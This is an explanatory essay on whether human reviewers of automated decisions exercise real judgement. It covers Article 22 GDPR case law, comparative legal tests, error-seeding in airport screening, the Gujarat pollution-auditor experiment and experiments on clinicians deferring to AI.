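Some kinds of decision could hardly involve a person each time. The foundation WIE International has brought a further claim under Article 22 over the software that sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride, as set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*. Uber could not have two employees in Kraków, where its risk team was based, review every match between a passenger and a driver. If Article 22 covers these decisions, Uber will need one of the article's exceptions, and a review team will be of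 little use.

### When the score has already decided

While the Amsterdam court examined the reviewers, the EU's Court of Justice considered in the SCHUFA case how much of the decision was left to a person. Schufa is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant with a negative score asked how the agency had calculated it, and Schufa described only the basic workings of its system, saying the rest was a commercial secret. Schufa argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

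In December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had recommended this result in March. Biber (2024) explains in *Between Humans and Machines* that Pikamäe thought a lender's role can become purely formal when the score largely determines the answer. He was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender were treated as making a decision. Applicants would have to seek an explanation from a company that does not know how the score works, while the agency that does know could say it had made no decision.

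If a lender buys credit scores from an agency like Schufa and refuses almost everyone with a low score, the agency has made an automated decision before the case reaches the lender's loan reviewer. This is true even if the reviewer has a job title, full authority and the right to open any file.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The German court that referred the case cited regulators' experience that the score was decisive in lending. A lender that assessed applicants independently might still agree with most scores, so the best evidence would come from comparing applicants whose files are alike except for their scores. If a low score leads to refusal whatever else is in the file, the lender is drawing on it strongly.

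SCHUFA brings the credit score under Article 22, with its exceptions and safeguards, but does not prohibit a lender from relying on it. An Italian court had gone further in 2019, in a case about software that sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber reports that the Administrative Court of Lazio allowed automation only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in official decisions. The court said that even perfect software could not replace the inquiry and judgement of a human official. On that view, a public body could not justify an empty review by showing that the software made no mistakes.

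### Four tests compared

Organisations now have several official descriptions of real human involvement. Data-protection regulators across the EU adopted guidance on Article 22 in 2017 and revised it in 2018. The idea that a reviewer must be more than a token comes from this guidance. Zwenne (2022) notes in lecture slides that, under the same guidance, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the software's recommendation and considers other factors.

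In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not fully define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, but this guidance predates the Act, and the ICO put it under review when the Act passed.

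California's privacy regulator wrote a definition of human involvement into its rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules came into force in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as lending and hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to appoint suitable overseers. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

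| | EU guidance on the GDPR | UK Act and ICO guidance | California's rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can go against the recommendation (ICO) | Can make or change the decision on the basis of their own analysis | Has the necessary authority, and the system lets them disregard or reverse its output |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Competent to go against the recommendation (ICO) | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has the necessary competence and training, and is aware of automation bias |
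| Information | Considers all the relevant data | Weighs the recommendation with the input data and other factors (ICO) | Reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information | Can understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but overseers must have the necessary "support" |
| Proof | Organisation records the degree and stage of human involvement in its impact assessment | Reviewers who routinely agree should be able to show that they genuinely assessed the output (ICO) | The definition requires no particular record | Organisation monitors the system and keeps its automatic logs for at least six months |

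None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review, and it would be hard to set one that suited both a photograph and a mortgage. Time can still matter indirectly, because a judge could conclude that 1.2 seconds is too short for a reviewer to analyse "any other information that is relevant", as California requires. The loan reviewer's 63 seconds per case would be harder to challenge if the lender said there was little relevant information to read.

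California's wording also concerns what the reviewer does. Under the AI Act, an overseer must be suitable and the system must permit intervention, but an organisation could meet both conditions with a trained, authorised employee who never opens a file. In California, that employee would not count as human involvement, because nobody would have reviewed and analysed the information. The AI Act requires the overseer to understand more about the system. A doctor who reads every page of a patient's record and knows how to interpret and use the software's output might satisfy the Californian definition without knowing that the software performs badly for patients over eighty.

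California's rules exempt businesses with real human involvement, which creates the incentive Green identified in the GDPR to add a human reviewer. By contrast, the AI Act's duties apply to the system, so a lender generally cannot avoid them by appointing someone to sign off on decisions.

Britain's new rules allow most significant decisions to be fully automated, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about automated decisions and let them comment, ask for human review and contest the result. A lender that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to hire a reviewer for show, though having one could still let it avoid providing these safeguards. Applicants may benefit if the few who ask for a review get a careful one, instead of everyone getting 63 seconds, but they lose out if most people who are wrongly refused never ask.

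All four tests are weakest on proof. An organisation can record that a reviewer took part at the final stage and keep six months of system logs without knowing whether she has ever stopped an error. The ICO's guidance comes closest to addressing this by treating routine agreement as a reason to ask for evidence. But it asks only for evidence that reviewers assessed the output, which does not show that they could recognise a bad one.

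### The complaint about IPIC

A complaint to the ICO may show how a regulator applies such a test to a review role already in use. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained about IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. IPIC prompts officials for a reason only when they reject its recommendation. According to *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, caseworkers receive unclear and inconsistent guidance, and "design nudges" encourage them to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The complaint argues that the human review is inadequate and that some decisions may therefore be solely automated, in breach of Article 22. As of May 2026, Privacy International had reported no decision from the ICO.

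The allegation about review is one of eight in Privacy International's complaint. The others include objections to the amount of data the tools process, the legal basis for using it and the lack of information for migrants. The ICO could uphold several of these without deciding whether an official who clicks "accept" is meaningfully involved.

If the ICO does decide the complaint, it will have to choose which person's role to examine. The Home Office relies on the later step in which an official enters the action in another system. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, that step would not settle whether the review is real, because the official might draw so strongly on the recommendation that the step is a formality. But British courts and regulators do not have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit. It would also help to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, what the officials knew, what they looked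 at beyond the recommendation, and how often that changed the result. The complaint began under the old Article 22, so a ruling might not settle how the ICO will read the 2025 Act.

### Better review or better paperwork

The American employment cases are a good argument for detailed tests. A rule that lists authority, competence and relevant information gives judges specific things to check, which makes it harder for them to accept whatever procedure an organisation has chosen. Honest organisations also no longer have to guess what is expected of them, and reviewers can quote the rule. If the loan reviewer worked in California, she could tell the head of operations that the lender was claiming a level of analysis she had no time to do.

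But an organisation can also use a list to work out which documents to prepare. The lender can put the reviewer's authority in her job description, cite a certificate from a half-day course as proof of her competence, and add a link to the applicant's file so that the log records her opening it. Its lawyers might notice that Uber's case against the fourth driver succeeded because of an interview. The lender could then have someone telephone each applicant, read out a script and save the recording. It would have evidence for every item on the list but would still refuse the same people, which would be another means–ends gap.

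The harassment case suggests that detailed guidance is not enough by itself. The federal equal employment agency had published guidelines advising employers to let staff bypass a harassing supervisor and to protect them from retaliation. The employer's policy did neither, but the judge dismissed the guidelines as non-binding. In Amsterdam, both courts had the same short European guidance on token involvement and reached opposite conclusions about three of the drivers. A longer text might have changed the first ruling, but the second court ruled differently because its judges asked for evidence from actual cases.

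Detailed tests are therefore likely to improve review when someone outside the organisation uses them to ask such questions. Otherwise, they are likely to improve mainly the paperwork. This judgement is based on a few cases and a body of older employment law. To test it directly, researchers would need to compare the share of errors that reviewers catch under vague and detailed rules, but none of the four texts requires organisations to measure this.

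Courts and regulators can also take years to examine a company's review process. The French complaint that led to Uber's 2026 fine was made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The regulator decided the case six years later, about four years after the conduct it punished had ended, and Uber's appeal is still to come. A company deciding today how much time to give its reviewers may reasonably expect that nobody with the power to demand evidence will look at their work for years.

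## Changes that let reviewers affect outcomes

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they review, rather than waiting for a court to find out. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, because real bombs are too rare to show which screeners would find one.

### Planting errors among real cases

The airport system, called threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something. If the system planted the item, it immediately shows her that it did, and she checks the image again with the item removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. If she lets a planted item through, the system records a miss.

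In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. The system planted an image in about 3 per cent of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the hit rate.

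The researchers compared these scores with covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 per cent of them. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images was associated with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. But hit rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of planted weapons will probably find fewer of the real ones. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough ranking. An average of 214 were needed for scores reliable enough to justify consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

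The loan reviewer who handles 50 refusals a day could receive one seeded case a day, perhaps an old refusal that the lender has since reversed, with the personal details changed. After a year she would have seen 220 seeded cases, and the lender could estimate her catch rate on such errors to within about 7 percentage points. Reviewing these cases would take her about 30 hours a year. The lender would also have to make sure that none of them produced a letter to a real person.

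Seeded cases can change her behaviour as well as measure it. She would now meet 220 planted errors and 110 real ones, so at least two-thirds of her wrong approvals would be traced to her. In the decision model, that lowers her threshold for objecting from an impossible 117 per cent to 18 per cent, if her manager takes a missed planted error as seriously as a real one. Errors would also seem more common, which should make her readier to report them. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* reports that volunteers found more of the rare targets after researchers misled them about how many they had missed. A lender should not lie to its staff, but with seeded cases it could tell them about errors they had actually missed.

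This works only if the reviewer cannot tell which cases are planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. By their ratings, 34 per cent of such images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The figure was 65 per cent when the system put the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it put the weapon in a bag, so an airport could remove most of these flaws by planting weapons only in bags.

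Average hit rates at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the test pictures, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The system also recorded no usable data on false alarms, so a screener could have raised her hit rate by pressing the button more often. A lender should therefore vary its planted errors and also count reviewers' needless objections.

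Seeded cases test only for errors that someone has anticipated. To find other errors, the lender needs independent re-checks of real files that the reviewer has signed. These re-checks can also become a formality if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's answer or works for a manager who doesn't want to hear about mistakes. A large experiment in India included re-checks in a broader reform that also addressed who the reviewer worked for.

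### Changing who hires and pays the reviewer

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends a report to the state's pollution control board. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

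Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it, for the audits of 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
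- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

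| Particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but some remained, as the 39 per cent in the table suggests.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were less likely to report compliance at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at their other plants. This suggests that the new arrangement made auditors more honest and did not merely attract honest ones.

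About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Plant operators had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been able to act on the findings.

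The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and re-checks have less effect on an auditor whose future business depends on a reputation for leniency.

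The loan reviewer is in a similar position to the old auditors, because the head of operations sets her workload and wants refusals sent quickly. The lender could have its board's risk committee appoint her, set her budget and decide her pay. These changes would be a formality if the head of operations still wrote her annual appraisal. In Gujarat, a second engineer could check an auditor's accuracy by measuring the same chimney within days. Paying the loan reviewer for accuracy would be harder, because two experienced underwriters can disagree about the same loan.

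The auditors' fee nearly doubled, and the re-checks cost extra, but the regulator had considered the reports produced under the old fee useless for enforcement.

### Making approval as much work as objection

The Home Office's IPIC tool prompts officials for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. Asking for a reason when they accept one too would correct this imbalance, but it can take a lot of time. If the loan reviewer spent three minutes writing a note on each of her 50 daily cases, the notes would take two and a half hours, and her reading time per file would fall from more than eight minutes to about five and a half.

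In a less time-consuming version, she would explain a random tenth of her decisions, whether or not she signed, which would take 15 minutes a day. Signing would still involve a little less writing, since a colleague who reopens a file always needs a line or two about what to look for, but she could no longer rely on it to avoid writing.

Reviewers can easily turn a comment box into a formality by pasting "file reviewed, refusal appropriate" into it every time. A narrower question makes this harder. For example, a lender could ask for the date of the credit record or the strongest fact in the applicant's favour, which the reviewer would have to open the file to find.

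Some organisations deliberately make it harder for reviewers to override software. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides of its child-welfare tool, and Green lists such requirements among the practices that researchers should evaluate. The extra work can help where most overrides are mistaken, because it stops careless ones, but where reviewers mostly object for good reasons, it leaves more of the software's errors uncorrected. An organisation could find out which applies by removing the requirement for half of its reviewers and comparing how many incorrect and how many correct decisions each group overturns.

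Reviewers also need protection if their objections turn out to be wrong. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research indicating that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An employer can reduce the risk by paying a reviewer's legal costs, promising not to discipline her for a mistaken objection made in good faith, and leaving the resulting delays out of her performance figures. "Good faith" could mean that she pointed to something specific in the file. Without a condition like this, the promise would also cover a reviewer who rejects cases at random.

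Protecting reviewers from penalties for mistaken objections works best alongside seeded cases or re-checks. In the decision model, if a fifth of wrong approvals are traced back to the reviewer, removing the penalty lowers her threshold for objecting from 47 to 20 per cent. If only one in fifty is traced back, she never objects, even without the penalty.

A manager can also quietly break a written promise without consequence. The lender can check for this by comparing the pay, appraisals and workloads of reviewers who object often with those of equally accurate reviewers who rarely object.

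The argument for both changes rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Relying on argument in this way is common in the field. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language model applications and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

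If reviewers follow the machine because they see its answer first, hiding that answer until they have made up their minds should help. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. Green also cites studies in which people working with algorithms got better results when they made a preliminary decision.

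Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no such benefit in an experiment published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

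The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, and then made it deteriorate. It was correct on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As a further clue in the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen came from different recordings.

In that final block, the physicians who judged first got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, these figures also show how often each group caught the AI's errors. The 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Over all 40 recordings, the two groups did about equally well.

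The physicians who judged first were about as accurate in their initial answers about murmurs at the end as at the start, but they gave up some correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

A reviewer who forms her own answer first must still decide whom to trust when the machine disagrees, and here physicians may have doubted themselves because of the advertised 96 per cent. Deferring can be sensible if the machine is good. The clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing it and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. When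 they rejected the AI's advice, their final diagnosis was right only 32 per cent of the time.

The heart-sound experiment was a small laboratory study using an AI that collapsed within 40 cases. A real fault might be subtler or intermittent, and so probably harder to notice. The result does not rule out a benefit in other tasks, or for reviewers trained in how such systems fail. But an organisation should test this remedy on its own reviewers before assuming that it works.

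Judging first does produce a useful record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and checking for changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. With this record and a set of re-checked files, the lender could see how often its reviewer drops a correct answer after seeing the software's result. Judging first may also help the reviewer if someone sues, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

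This takes longer because the reviewer has to assess each application from the beginning. If she has only 63 seconds, she will probably enter "refuse" every time to unlock the next screen, and the lender will have a record of independent judgements that she never made.

### Fewer decisions, or an automated check

The lender could also shorten the reviewer's queue, which none of the changes so far does. It sends out 400 refusals a day, or 88,000 a year, and if 1 per cent are wrong, that makes 880 mistakes a year. Suppose an automated check for warning signs, such as an old credit record, picks out 20 refusals a day that together contain 60 per cent of the mistakes. The reviewer now has 21 minutes for each file instead of 63 seconds, and 12 per cent of the files she reads are wrong. If she catches four-fifths of those, she stops 422 of the 880 mistakes. The other 380 refusals a day, which contain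 352 of the year's mistakes, go out without any human review.

She could also decide questions that affect many applications at once. If thirty refusals depend on the same out-of-date credit file, one decision to correct the file settles them all. Approving a new rule for dealing with old records could affect thousands of applicants, which would justify spending a week on it. A bad rule would also affect thousands, so the lender should test it on past applications first.

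For some routine approvals, the lender could remove the human reviewer. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, the automated check caught far more than the human testers did. If a second person then reviewed the check by approving its output case by case, they would be in the same position as the original reviewer.

Testing the check is easier than watching it. The lender can run it on thousands of old files overnight, including files with known errors, and repeat the test after every software change. Someone must also re-check a random sample of the refusals the check let through, and have the power to change the check or switch it off. Schlicker and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, where hospitals and developers can monitor patterns across many patients and may notice a malfunction that a busy physician would miss.

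The check will miss any mistake it shares with the software. If both rely on the same out-of-date credit record, the check will not flag the wrong refusal that results. The check can also become symbolic if a lender that wants few interruptions sets it to flag almost nothing, and a committee renews that setting every quarter without looking at the missed cases.

### Proving that the human check works before adoption

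Organisations usually adopt the software first and then ask a person to make it safe. Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human check in writing, and to get the public or an elected body to approve that justification before they use the algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight.

Under Green's proposal, the agency first asks whether to use an algorithm in the decision. Green would ban some uses, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open testing and how much the decision needs individual judgement.

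| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mainly or entirely | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, mainly or entirely |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, he would let the algorithm assist only if rigorous research shows that it improves people's decisions. In the bottom-left cell, he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

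If the plan includes a human reviewer, the agency must then show that the reviewer can do the job. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public, to find out where people have trouble working with the system, and then testing the staff who will use it. The agency also needs a plan to monitor those staff afterwards. He would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency proves otherwise. None of the policies he had examined when he wrote in 2022 required such a test before adoption.

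To run the test, an agency has to say what its reviewer is supposed to achieve, which is harder than it sounds. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green objects that a tool can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that changes none.

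For the final stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval before they use it. Federal agencies could use the existing procedure for new regulations, publishing a proposal and responding to public comments.

Testing causes delay, which can also do harm. Suppose a benefits agency's staff get 4 per cent of decisions wrong, and the software with a working review would get 2 per cent wrong. At 400 decisions a day, a six-month trial would lead to about 880 more wrong decisions than adopting the software immediately. If the error rates were reversed, the trial would prevent the same number. The agency cannot know which is the case without some testing, so it makes sense to start with a short trial and extend it only if the result is unclear.

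Reviewers who do well in a two-hour trial may still learn to approve by habit over the following year, so the monitoring that Green asks for is essential. Seeded cases would be a good way to do it. His process can also become a formality if the vendor writes the justification, the trial uses only obvious errors and the council approves the report without reading it. A private lender has no city council, so its board or regulator would have to demand the evidence.

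### When to abolish the role

Some reviewers will still catch almost nothing after the organisation has given them time, records and protection, and their salaries are then hard to justify. If a reviewer costs $60,000 a year and a wrong refusal costs an applicant $2,000, she has to prevent at least 30 more wrong refusals a year than she causes to cover her salary. She may also make the results worse. When the AI in the heart-sound experiment was still working well, it was right 90 per cent of the time, but the physicians using it were right only 81 per cent. A reviewer's signature may also reassure customers about a system they ought to question.

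A low catch rate does not always justify abolishing the role. In a year with only three errors, a good reviewer could miss two by bad luck. Where a mistake could kill someone, a single successful objection may be worth many years of salary. Some laws also require a reviewer, such as the state laws that require a doctor to review medical denials, so only the legislature could abolish those roles.

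If the lender abolishes its review role, it can automate the refusals openly. It would tell applicants that software made the decision and move the reviewer to appeals. If 2 per cent of the 400 people refused each day appealed, she would have 52 minutes for each appeal. But at the 0.2 per cent rate alleged in the UnitedHealth complaint, she would see fewer than one appeal a day. The lender should have her spend the spare time re-checking a random sample of the other refusals. When she finds a mistake, the lender should look for the same fault in every other file.

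The alternative is to stop using the software and let people decide, which is slower and more expensive. Green argues that officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve it or give it up. In his starkest example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks no human check could make this use acceptable and that cities should ban it. Someone less opposed to the technology might reply that a lead that is usually wrong can still be useful if officers can rule out the wrong people without harming them, which the Detroit police failed to do.
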